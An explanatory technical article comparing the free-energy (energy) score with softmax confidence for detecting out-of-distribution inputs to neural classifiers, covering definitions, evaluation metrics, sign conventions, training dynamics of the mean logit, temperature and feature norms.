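# Free energy compared with softmax confidence as a sign of how familiar an input is to a classifier

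## What are logits, softmax confidence and free energy?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into ten kinds of object or news stories into subjects. Most classifiers today are neural networks. For an input x, a network with K classes computes K numbers called logits, f_1(x) to f_K(x), one for each class. A logit can be positive or negative and has no upper limit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

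The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides by the sum so that the results add up to 1:

p(y | x) = exp f_y(x) / Σ_k exp f_k(x)

Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for car. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 158.5, gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The largest, 93.6%, is the softmax confidence. Many papers call it the maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

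Training adjusts the network's weights so that the correct class receives a high probability. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. If the image above shows a cat, the loss is 0.07; if it shows a car, the loss is 4.07. Training averages this loss over many labelled examples, all of which belong to one of the K classes, and changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average. The loss has no term for inputs outside these classes, and softmax divides 100% among the K classes whatever the input is.

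An input is in-distribution, or familiar, if it comes from the same source as the classifier's training data. An out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, input comes from another source and usually belongs to a class that was absent from training. For a network trained on handwritten digits, a handwritten letter is near out-of-distribution because it resembles the training data, while a square of random pixels is far out-of-distribution. A classifier in use will eventually receive unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should flag difficult cases for a human.

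Detecting such inputs requires a familiarity score, a single number per input that tends to be higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. Softmax confidence is an obvious candidate because every classifier of this type already produces it. Free energy is another, and it can be calculated from the same logits with almost no extra computation.

### The definition of free energy

The free energy of an input is minus the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator:

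F(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x)

Let S(x) = −F(x) be the energy score. For the cat image the sum is 158.5, so S(x) = 5.07 and F(x) = −5.07. A higher S(x), or equivalently a lower F(x), is taken as a sign that the input is more familiar.

LogSumExp, a smooth version of the maximum, computes S(x) from the logits. Its value is always greater than the maximum logit, by a margin of at most log K, reaching log K when all the logits are equal. With three classes the margin is at most 1.10, and for the cat image it is only 0.07 because the cat logit is well ahead of the other two. In most cases, then, the energy score is close to the maximum logit, which is itself a familiarity score. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) proposes the maximum logit as a new baseline for classifiers with many classes.

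Some formulas include a temperature T, a positive number that divides the logits before the exponentials:

F_T(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the definition above. As T shrinks towards zero, −F_T(x) approaches the maximum logit. As T grows, it approaches the average of the logits plus T log K, and a single large logit affects the score less. The T log K term is the same for every input. The cat image scores 5.07 at T = 1 and 5.61 at T = 2. Scores at different temperatures are not comparable, so a threshold chosen at one temperature can't be used at another.

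### Where the name comes from

The word "energy" comes from statistical physics by way of energy-based models, which assign a number, the energy, to every configuration of their variables and give likely configurations low energy. The probability of a configuration is exp(−E)/Z, where E is its energy and the partition function Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all configurations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) treats many methods in this form, including classifiers. For a classifier, a configuration is an input x with a label y, and its energy is minus the logit, E(x, y) = −f_y(x). A large logit for "cat" therefore means that the image paired with that label has low energy. When we fix the image and compare only the labels, the probability formula becomes exactly softmax.

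Free energy is used when some of a model's variables are summed over. *Boltzmann machines and energy-based models* (2017) describes networks with visible and hidden units, and defines the free energy of a visible pattern as minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(−E) over all hidden patterns. The free energy then replaces the energy in the formula for the visible pattern's probability. In a classifier, the label takes the place of the hidden units, and summing over labels gives F(x), which papers often call the Helmholtz free energy after the corresponding quantity in physics. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) gives the general form from physics as expected energy minus entropy, which agrees with the definition above. For the cat image, the average energy under the softmax probabilities is −4.79 and their entropy is 0.27, which gives −5.07 (up to rounding). Dai and Du use the same operation,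 a soft minimum of energies, to express a logical "or". This is a good way to read F(x), because it is low if the image fits at least one of cat, dog or car well.

The free energy principle in neuroscience, a theory of how brains perceive and act, shares some of this mathematics but is a separate subject.

### From a score to a detector

To use S(x) as a detector, we need a threshold, which we can set using familiar inputs held out of training. Training inputs are unsuitable because the network has already fitted them, so they can score higher than new inputs from the same source. With 1,000 held-out inputs, for example, we compute S(x) for each and set the threshold at the 5th percentile, so that 50 of the scores fall below it. The system then accepts a new input if its score is at or above the threshold and rejects it otherwise. When it rejects an input, it may withhold the label or pass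 the case to a person.

This detector is built to reject about 5% of familiar inputs. Building it requires no unfamiliar examples, which is useful because nobody can list in advance everything that might arrive. However, the threshold doesn't guarantee a limit on how many unfamiliar inputs will get through. The 5% is a convention, and an operator who worries more about unfamiliar inputs than false alarms can raise the threshold, which rejects more familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.

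Researchers compare two scores by computing both on a test set that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In an invented example, five familiar inputs have energy scores of 12.1, 10.4, 9.8, 7.6 and 5.2, and five unfamiliar inputs have energy scores of 9.1, 6.3, 4.8, 3.9 and 2.7.

| Familiar input's score | Unfamiliar scores below it | Number below |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1 | 9.1, 6.3, 4.8, 3.9, 2.7 | 5 |
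| 10.4 | 9.1, 6.3, 4.8, 3.9, 2.7 | 5 |
| 9.8 | 9.1, 6.3, 4.8, 3.9, 2.7 | 5 |
| 7.6 | 6.3, 4.8, 3.9, 2.7 | 4 |
| 5.2 | 4.8, 3.9, 2.7 | 3 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random familiar input scores above a random unfamiliar one. Here, the familiar input scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 88%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC uses no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score by its logarithm, or adding 100 to each, would not change the AUROC.

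FPR95 (FPR stands for false positive rate) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. By convention, familiar inputs are the positives, so an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts is a false positive. With only five familiar inputs, rejecting one would lower acceptance to 80%, so the threshold has to be 5.2, which accepts all five. That threshold also accepts two of the five unfamiliar inputs, those with scores of 9.1 and 6.3, so the FPR95 is 40%.

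FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring familiar inputs. If the lowest one had scored 4.0 instead of 5.2, the threshold would have dropped with it and a third unfamiliar input would have passed, raising the FPR95 from 40% to 60%. The AUROC would have fallen only from 88% to 84%. A real test set has thousands of inputs, so no single one matters this much, but FPR95 is still sensitive to the lowest familiar scores.

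Both numbers depend on the unfamiliar inputs the tester chose as well as on the score, because inputs that resemble the training data are harder to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text and used softmax confidence to detect words from other sources. The AUROC was 80% for words from tweets and 61% for words from weblogs, which are closer in style to newswire.

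### A short history of the two scores

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence, the earlier of the two measures, in 2016 as a baseline for detecting a classifier's mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, and tested it on images, text and speech. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still not trivial to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel's own results gave a reason to look for other measures. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average softmax confidence was 91%, far too high to be the probability of a correct answer. But most real digits scored even higher, so softmax confidence was still useful for ranking inputs, with an AUROC of 90%.

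Free energy comes from research on generative models, which learn what the inputs look like. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) showed that the logits of any classifier define an energy for inputs as well as for labels, and that this energy is minus the LogSumExp of the logits. They observed that adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities, so ordinary classifiers have a spare degree of freedom. They then used this freedom to train networks to model the inputs as well as the labels, though such training is slow and can be unstable.

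In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) computed the free energy from the logits of an ordinary, already trained classifier, without special training, and used its negative as a familiarity score. In one example, they compared a photograph of the kind the network had trained on with a picture of a house number, a kind of image it had not trained on. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively. They also varied the temperature from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher values made familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart. They recommended T = 1, which leaves the user nothing to tune. The paper made the energy score a standard alternative to softmax confidence. It also introduced a way to fine-tune a network to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

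*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses free energy for more than accepting or rejecting inputs. It describes free energy as a "model-aware" measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned rather than from ambiguity in the data. The measure is model-aware at least in the sense that it is computed from a particular network's logits, so the same image can score as familiar for one network and unfamiliar for another. The paper applies it to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a prediction set, which is a set of labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. The energy score weights the quantity that decides which labels enter the set, so the set tends to be small for a high-scoring input and large for a low-scoring one.

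### Signs and symbols in the literature

Papers and software use different names and symbols for these quantities, which causes mistakes. Grathwohl and colleagues write E(x) for what is F(x) above. Liu and colleagues do the same, and use F for the softmax output. They call E(x) the "energy score", so a lower score means a more familiar input, but they reverse the sign when they set thresholds and draw graphs. Akhavan Attar and colleagues write F(x) for the free energy, as here, and S(x, y) for the score used to decide which labels enter a prediction set. Their main text has a factor of τ, their symbol for the temperature, in front of the logarithm, but their appendix has 1/τ. The two versions are the same when the temperature is 1.

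The sign also needs checking in code. The energy detector in pytorch-ood, a Python library for this task, divides the logits by T, takes their LogSumExp and multiplies the result by −T. This gives F_T(x), which is higher for less familiar inputs. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.energy* calls this score the "negative energy", which most readers of Liu and colleagues would take to mean S(x). Anyone who therefore treated high values as familiar would rank every input backwards, and the AUROC of 88% in the invented example would become 12%. Passing in the logits 5, 2 and 1 with T = 1 shows which score a function returns, because S(x) is 5.07 and F(x) is −5.07.

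## What does free energy keep that softmax confidence discards?

A short formula links softmax confidence and the energy score. Let M(x) be the maximum logit. Softmax confidence is exp M(x) divided by a sum whose logarithm is S(x), so taking the logarithm of the confidence gives

log(softmax confidence) = M(x) − S(x)

For the cat image, with logits 5, 2 and 1, the difference is 5 − 5.066 = −0.066, and exp(−0.066) equals the confidence, 93.6%. An image with logits 50, 47 and 46 would have the same confidence, but its energy score would be 50.066. Confidence depends on the gap between S(x) and M(x), not on how large either is.

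The limits on that distance given earlier hold because a sum of K positive terms is greater than its largest term and at most K times as large:

M(x) < S(x) ≤ M(x) + log K

Log K is 2.30 for 10 classes, 4.61 for 100 and 6.91 for 1,000. By the first formula, the distance between the energy score and the maximum logit is also minus the logarithm of the confidence, which is 0.69 at 50% confidence and 0.01 at 99%. The two scores are therefore almost equal when the network's confidence is at least 99%. They differ noticeably only when the network spreads its probability over several classes, and they can differ more when there are more classes.

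### Why the two terms cancel

Liu and colleagues use this formula to explain why softmax confidence is a weak sign of familiarity. Training tends to give familiar inputs larger logits, which raises both M(x) and S(x). Confidence depends on the difference between them, so most of the increase cancels. They conclude that confidence is a "biased scoring function".

The same cancellation occurs in a real network, a classifier for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The photograph has an energy score of 11.19 and the house number has one of 7.11. The formula gives maximum logits of about 11.2 and 7.1. The maximum logit and the energy score are both about 4.1 lower for the house number, while the logarithm of the confidence differs by only about 0.01.

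Akhavan Attar and colleagues give a similar pair from a network trained on CIFAR-100. The energy scores were 32.49 and 14.08, and the confidences were 1.0 and 0.998. Both images came from CIFAR-100, however, so this pair compares an easy input with a hard one rather than a familiar input with an unfamiliar one. The network classified the higher-scoring image correctly but ranked the other image's true class 27th out of 100. The hard image's 14.08 is higher than the familiar photograph's 11.19 in the other network, but energy scores from different networks are not comparable.

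The cancellation is arithmetic, so it happens for every input. It does harm only if the level of the logits carries information about familiarity that the distance between M(x) and S(x) does not. The two pairs are illustrations and can't settle this. In both, softmax confidence puts the images in the same order as the energy score, because 1.0 is greater than 0.99 and 0.998, so a test that looked only at order would find no difference between the scores.

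### Adding to the logits and multiplying them

We can change the "scale" of a set of logits by adding the same number to every logit (a shift) or by multiplying every logit by the same number. Softmax confidence responds differently to these two changes.

The spare degree of freedom that Grathwohl and colleagues observed is a shift, which adds the same constant c to every logit. This multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels in softmax but raises S(x) by exactly c. The logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) differ by a shift of 5. Both give a confidence of 0.9995, but their energy scores are 10.0005 and 5.0005. No formula based on the softmax probabilities can recover the difference, because the probabilities are identical. In *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion*, Xu, Regol and colleagues (2026) prove this for summaries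 such as entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. They work on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, and use free energy to detect unfamiliar nodes partly for this reason. An unfamiliar node that lowered all the logits equally would change the free energy but not the entropy.

Multiplying the logits by a constant changes both scores. Doubling (4, −2, −2) to (8, −4, −4) raises the energy score from 4.005 to 8.000 and the confidence from 0.995 to 0.99999. The confidence saturates, meaning it gets so close to its upper limit of 1 that further increases are hard to see.

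Confidence scores keep their order as they saturate near 1 (0.99999 is still higher than 0.995), and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order. Converting the confidence c into log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)), removes the ceiling at 1 and keeps the same order. In this example, the log-odds rise from 5.3 to 11.3. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding makes the computed confidence exactly 1 once the log-odds pass about 17, so all inputs beyond that point tie. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits avoids these ties, but there is no similar remedy for a shift.

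The energy score discards information too. The logits (4, 4, 4) and (5.1, −5, −5) both have an energy score of about 5.10, although softmax assigns each class a probability of 1/3 in the first case and assigns one class a probability of almost 1 in the second.

| Logits | Maximum logit | Mean logit | Energy score | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 10 | 4.33 | 10.0005 | 0.9995 |
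| (5, −3, −4) | 5 | −0.67 | 5.0005 | 0.9995 |
| (4, −2, −2) | 4 | 0 | 4.005 | 0.995 |
| (8, −4, −4) | 8 | 0 | 8.000 | 0.99999 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 5.099 | 0.333 |
| (5.1, −5, −5) | 5.1 | −1.63 | 5.100 | 0.9999 |

These differences can change which of two inputs appears more familiar. Suppose a familiar photograph shows an animal that could be a cat or a dog, and its logits are (10, 9.5, 0). Its confidence is only 62%, but its energy score is 10.47. An unfamiliar object with logits (5, −3, −4) has a much higher confidence but an energy score of only 5.00, so the energy score ranks this pair correctly and confidence does not. The energy score can also rank a pair incorrectly. If an unfamiliar object had logits (4, 4, 4) and a familiar photograph had (5, −3, −4), the unfamiliar object would have the slightly higher energy score, 5.10 against 5.00. Both softmax confidence and the maximum logit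 would rank this pair correctly.

### What the smaller logits contribute

The last example went wrong because the energy score rises with every logit, not only the largest. If we raise one of the smaller logits by a tiny amount, S(x) rises by that amount times the class's probability, the logarithm of the confidence falls by the same quantity, and the maximum logit does not change. Raising the smaller logits therefore makes an input look more familiar by the energy score, less familiar by softmax confidence, and no different by the maximum logit.

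Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, make the same comparison and test the scores on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For three of these networks they report the following FPR95 values:

| Network | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.82% | 80.26% | 86.06% |
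| MobileNetV3 | 74.95% | 66.39% | 64.33% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.19% | 47.94% | 48.67% |

Each score is the best on one network. To see why, Shijo and colleagues sorted each image's logits by size and compared familiar and unfamiliar images at each rank, such as the 2nd or the 190th largest logit. Which group had the higher values depended on the rank, and the pattern varied from network to network. A formula that always counts the smaller logits in favour of familiarity, or always against it, will therefore suit some networks better than others. With 1,000 classes, the smaller logits can raise the energy score by as much as 6.91, so the choice matters more than it would with ten.

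### How much depends on the mean logit?

A shift is the only thing that softmax removes from a set of logits. To see what this means for the energy score, take the logarithm of the softmax formula, which gives log p_k = f_k(x) − S(x) for each class k, where p_k is the class's probability. Averaging over all K classes and rearranging gives

S(x) = mean logit − mean of log p_k

The cat image has a mean logit of 2.67 and a mean log probability of −2.40, so S(x) is again 2.67 − (−2.40) = 5.07. The mean log probability depends only on the softmax probabilities, so the mean logit is the only information in the logits that the full set of probabilities lacks.

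If the mean logit were the same for every input, we could calculate the energy score from the probabilities alone, apart from a constant. Softmax confidence would still discard information because it keeps only the largest probability. For example, suppose the mean logit is zero and two inputs have the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.099, 0.001). Both have a confidence of 90%, but their energy scores are 2.03 and 3.11. The second input scores higher because the network gives one class a probability of only 0.001. Very small probabilities have a large effect on the mean log probability, and rounding them to zero would make the score impossible to calculate.

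Whether the mean logit is nearly constant depends on how the network was trained. The derivation below suggests that it often will be, though this has not been measured here.

The cross-entropy loss for an image with label y is S(x) − f_y(x). Its derivative with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class. If the cat image has the label "cat", the three derivatives are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. The derivatives always add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1 and there is one correct class.

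The last layer of a typical classifier computes each logit as f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k. Here h(x) is the feature vector, the list of numbers the earlier layers pass to the last one, w_k is a row of weights for class k, and b_k is a constant called the bias. The gradient for row w_k is the derivative for logit k multiplied by h(x), so the gradients for all the rows also add up to zero. Plain gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of each gradient, so individual rows change but their mean stays where it was before training, and so does the mean of the biases.

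*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) proves this for the output layer of language models, which is a classifier with one class for each token (a word or part of a word). The proof also covers gradient descent with momentum, in which each step includes part of the previous ones. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives the same result from a symmetry. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits equally, which doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction.

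An input's mean logit is the mean row of the weight matrix multiplied by the feature vector, plus the mean bias. If the weights start as independent random numbers centred on zero, the mean row is short, typically about a tenth as long as a single row when there are 100 classes. The mean row also has no effect on the loss, so training does not push feature vectors towards or away from it. The mean logit can still vary between inputs, but only through this short row, which is left over from the random starting weights.

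Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, reduces this remnant further. Kunin and colleagues show that the sum of the rows decays exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the data. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) extends this result to conserved quantities in general, with a theorem that derives their behaviour under weight decay from their behaviour without it.

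Training settings used in this field can leave very little of the mean row. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) reports momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001 for the networks it trained with cross-entropy. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, 40,000 steps with these settings would shrink the mean row to about 2% of its original length. Without momentum, it would keep about 67%. The same paper objects to treating the energy score as a measure of how likely an input is, because a shift can differ from input to input without changing any probability.

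### Measurements and exceptions

Kunin and colleagues checked their prediction on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet. They added up the last layer's weights over the classes and tracked the sums for 100 passes through the data. The sums matched the predicted exponential curves almost perfectly, and fell faster with stronger weight decay. The sums oscillated when momentum was 0.99, as the theory also predicted.

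This confirms what happens to the weights, but the experiment did not compare the mean logits of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This would be easy to test on a trained classifier. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) subtract the mean row from every row of a language model's output layer, which sets the mean logit to zero and leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) notes that this works whatever the size of the vector entering the layer. Doing the same to an image classifier, and also subtracting the mean bias, would remove the mean logit from the energy score without changing any predictions. Any change in AUROC would then measure the mean logit's contribution.

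The derivation fails for some training methods. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The gradients still add up to zero, but the steps may not, so the mean row can drift. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured this drift in language models with 125 million to 760 million parameters. After training with Adam, the mean row was 63% to 82% as long as the average row. When they changed Adam to use the same adjustment for every token, it was 1% to 3% as long. They trace the drift to the very uneven frequencies of tokens, so the mean row may drift less in an image classifier with equally common classes, but they did not test this.

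Extra terms in the loss can also move the mean logit. One example is z-loss, which adds a small multiple of S(x)² to the loss. Some developers of language models use it to stop logits from growing so large that rounding errors disrupt training. Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that z-loss does not force the mean logit to zero. But it does pull the energy scores of training inputs towards zero, which counteracts the high scores that a detector relies on to recognise familiar inputs.

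Training a network to separate the energies of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can lower all the logits of an unfamiliar input together, because the gradients of the loss for this do not sum to zero over the logits. Xu and colleagues include such a loss term in their detection experiments, so the common shift they describe may matter more in their networks than in a classifier trained only to predict labels.

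### What temperature changes

The energy score approaches the maximum logit at low temperatures, and the mean logit plus a constant at high ones. Expanding the exponentials for large T also gives the next term, which depends on how spread out the logits are:

energy score at T ≈ T log K + mean logit + (variance of the logits)/(2T)

At T = 1,000, the variance term is only about 0.0014 for the cat image, whose logits have a variance of 2.89. Unless the mean logit is constant across inputs to within a few thousandths, the mean will determine their order, and the information in the largest logit will have almost no influence.

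This may explain why detection got worse when Liu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1,000 in their CIFAR-10 network. They attribute the result to more uniform predictions, but the formula suggests more specifically that a high temperature reduces the energy score to little more than the mean logit. Even the small mean logit left after weight decay could then swamp the variance. The experiment does not prove this, because detection could also have got worse if the variance is itself a worse sign of familiarity than the energy score at T = 1.

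*Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from 2023, favours a high temperature for a network trained on unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. This training concentrates the scores of unfamiliar inputs near the minimum, and the paper argues that a large T then smooths the scores and widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A wider gap does not necessarily improve the ranking, but the advice to use T = 1 is based on networks without this extra training.

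Temperature has the opposite effect on softmax confidence. For large T, the confidence is approximately

1/K + (maximum logit − mean logit)/(KT)

so it ranks inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the mean. This removes the saturation, although a common shift still cancels. ODIN, an earlier detection method, combines a high temperature with small changes to the input that are meant to widen the difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later studies found that ODIN works mainly because the temperature brings the softmax score back to the scale of the logits. If the mean logit is nearly constant, the result is close to the maximum logit.

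ODIN therefore provides a rough test of the mean-logit argument. It uses only softmax probabilities, so it cannot benefit from a common shift. Liu and colleagues compared it with softmax confidence and the energy score, averaging over six sets of unfamiliar images:

| Training data | Measure | Softmax confidence | ODIN | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 51.04% | 35.71% | 33.01% |
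| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 90.90% | 91.09% | 91.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 80.41% | 74.64% | 73.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 75.53% | 77.43% | 79.56% |

ODIN achieves about 85% of the energy score's improvement over softmax confidence on both datasets when measured by FPR95. When measured by AUROC, it achieves only about a fifth on CIFAR-10 and just under half on CIFAR-100. The probabilities therefore still contain at least part of what softmax confidence discards. ODIN's changes to the input may account for some of its gain, and its settings need tuning, whereas the energy score needs none. The remaining difference could come from the mean logit, or from smaller probabilities that ODIN does not use effectively.

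## Why do familiar inputs produce larger logits?

The energy score is useful only if a classifier tends to give familiar inputs larger logits than unfamiliar ones. This tendency results from how training shapes a network's features and weights. The softmax formula doesn't require it, and some networks show it much more clearly than others.

### What makes a logit large

The last layer computes each logit as w_k · h(x) + b_k. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

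f_k(x) = ‖w_k‖ ‖h(x)‖ cos θ_k + b_k

Here ‖w_k‖ is the length of the weight vector for class k, ‖h(x)‖ (the feature norm) is the length of the feature vector, and θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The weights and biases are the same for every input, so the logits of two inputs can differ only if their feature norms or cosines differ.

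Suppose three classes have weight vectors of length 1, spaced 120° apart, and no biases. An image whose feature vector has norm 8 and points exactly along the cat class's weight vector has cosines of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which gives the logits (8, −4, −4). If the feature norm halves to 4 and the direction stays the same, the logits halve to (4, −2, −2). These are the same two sets of logits as earlier, so the energy score roughly halves while softmax confidence stays above 99%.

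A change of direction can also shrink the logits. Feature vectors often have hundreds of dimensions, so they can point partly in directions perpendicular to every weight vector. If the image's feature vector keeps its norm of 8 but turns 60° toward such a direction, all three cosines halve and the logits are again (4, −2, −2). The energy score is therefore the same for a short feature vector that matches the cat direction and a longer one that only partly matches it.

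Real networks roughly match this example. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) examined the last layers of five classifiers, from a small digit network to one with 1,000 classes. The biases were small, the weight vectors within each network had similar lengths, and the cosine between two of them was usually close to −1/(K − 1), the value for evenly spaced vectors. The weight vectors of related classes, such as breeds of dog, pointed in slightly more similar directions.

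### Does the loss reward a high energy score?

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the free energy of the training data and so raises its energy score, S(x). The gradient raises the correct logit and lowers the others. Since the correct logit dominates the sum inside S(x), they conclude that S(x) rises with it.

The loss for one example is the energy score minus the correct logit, S(x) − f_y(x), so it depends only on the gap between them, not on how large they are. Subtracting 100 from every logit of the cat image would leave its loss unchanged but lower its energy score from 5.07 to −94.93. Minimizing the S(x) term alone would even lower the energy score.

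To see which effect wins, consider one small gradient step on the logits themselves. With step size η, the correct logit rises by η(1 − p_y) and every other logit falls by ηp_k. Weighting each change by the class's probability gives the effect on the energy score:

change in S(x) ≈ η(p_y − Σ_k p_k²)

For the cat image with the label "cat", the bracket is 0.936 − 0.879 = 0.057, so the energy score rises. With the label "car", it is 0.017 − 0.879 = −0.862, so the energy score falls. The sum of the squared probabilities is never greater than the largest probability, so a small step never lowers the energy score of an example the network already classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues' conclusion therefore fits late training better than early training, when many examples are still misclassified. Real training changes weights that many inputs share, so this calculation gives only the direction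 in which one example's update moves its own score.

### Why the logits keep growing

Subtracting 100 from every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so in principle the loss could fall without any logit becoming large and positive. In practice, plain gradient descent and weight decay tend to keep the mean logit nearly constant, which prevents this. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) report direct evidence for this in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier with small initial weights and weight decay, and after training, each feature's weights summed to almost zero across the classes.

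If the mean logit is zero, the network can separate the correct logit from the others only by raising it and lowering them. To give the correct class a probability p, the correct logit must then be at least

((K − 1)/K) × log((K − 1)p/(1 − p))

It takes this minimum value when all the other logits are equal.

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Minimum correct logit, 3 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
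|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 5.1 | 8.2 | 11.4 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 6.6 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

The loss is above zero for any finite logits. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, multiplying their logits by a number greater than 1 always reduces the loss further. Going from (4, −2, −2) to (8, −4, −4) cuts it from 0.005 to 0.00001. The network can do this without learning anything new about the classes, by lengthening its weight vectors and feature vectors in the directions it has already learned. Liu and colleagues leave this step out of their argument. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) state in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* that training toward a probability of 1 for every example forces the feature and weight norms to be large. The gradient shrinks as the probability approaches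 1, and weight decay counteracts the growth in the weights, so the growth eventually slows or stops.

Logits can be large without a growing feature norm, because they also depend on the weights and cosines. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained with weight decay whose feature norms shrank overall but were still clearly larger for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. Growth in the feature norm can therefore explain why training inputs end up with large logits, but not why unfamiliar inputs end up with smaller ones.

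### Why unfamiliar inputs gain less

All inputs share the same weights, so a step that raises the cat logit of one photograph also changes the cat logit of every other input. For the last layer, we can calculate by how much. The step adds η(1 − p_y)h(x) to the cat weight vector, so the cat logit of another input x′ changes by

η(1 − p_y) h(x) · h(x′)

Suppose the training photograph's feature vector has norm 8. A new cat photograph with norm 8 and a cosine of 0.9 to it gives a dot product of 57.6. An unfamiliar object with norm 4 and a cosine of 0.3 gives 9.6, so its cat logit gains a sixth as much. If an unfamiliar object's feature vector closely resembled a cat's, its cat logit would gain as much as a real cat's.

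This calculation assumes that unfamiliar inputs have feature vectors that are shorter or point in a different direction. Pearce and colleagues explain why they often do. The early layers of a network detect general patterns, while the later ones specialise in whatever distinguishes the training classes. Filters in these later layers respond most strongly to inputs that match their weights. Unfamiliar inputs usually lack the patterns these filters detect, which makes the feature vector shorter, or contain them in unusual combinations, which turns it away from the weight vectors.

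To illustrate this, they trained a small network on three classes of handwritten digits and showed it pictures of clothing, then did the reverse. These are the ranges for the six familiar and four unfamiliar images they display for each network, with the product of the norm and the cosine added:

| Trained on | Shown | Feature norm | Largest cosine | Norm × cosine | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
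| Digits | Digits | 8.1–10.0 | 0.64–0.67 | 5.3–6.7 | 1.0 |
| Digits | Clothing | 1.3–3.9 | 0.23–0.58 | 0.3–2.3 | 0.56–0.99 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 5.4–11.3 | 0.56–0.73 | 3.0–6.4 | 1.0 |
| Clothing | Digits | 2.8–5.8 | 0.06–0.56 | 0.2–3.2 | 0.60–1.0 |

If the weight vectors have equal lengths and there are no biases, the maximum logit is proportional to the product of the norm and the cosine. In the digit network, this product is far lower for every item of clothing than for any digit. In the clothing network, the highest product for a digit (3.2) is slightly above the lowest for an item of clothing (3.0), so the maximum logit would probably rank that pair incorrectly. Ten images per network are too few to show much, but Pearce and colleagues found that both the norm and the largest cosine also tended to be lower for unfamiliar inputs in larger networks trained on several datasets.

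They also searched for inputs that a digit network would classify with high confidence. They reduced the digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and fed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable features of digits.

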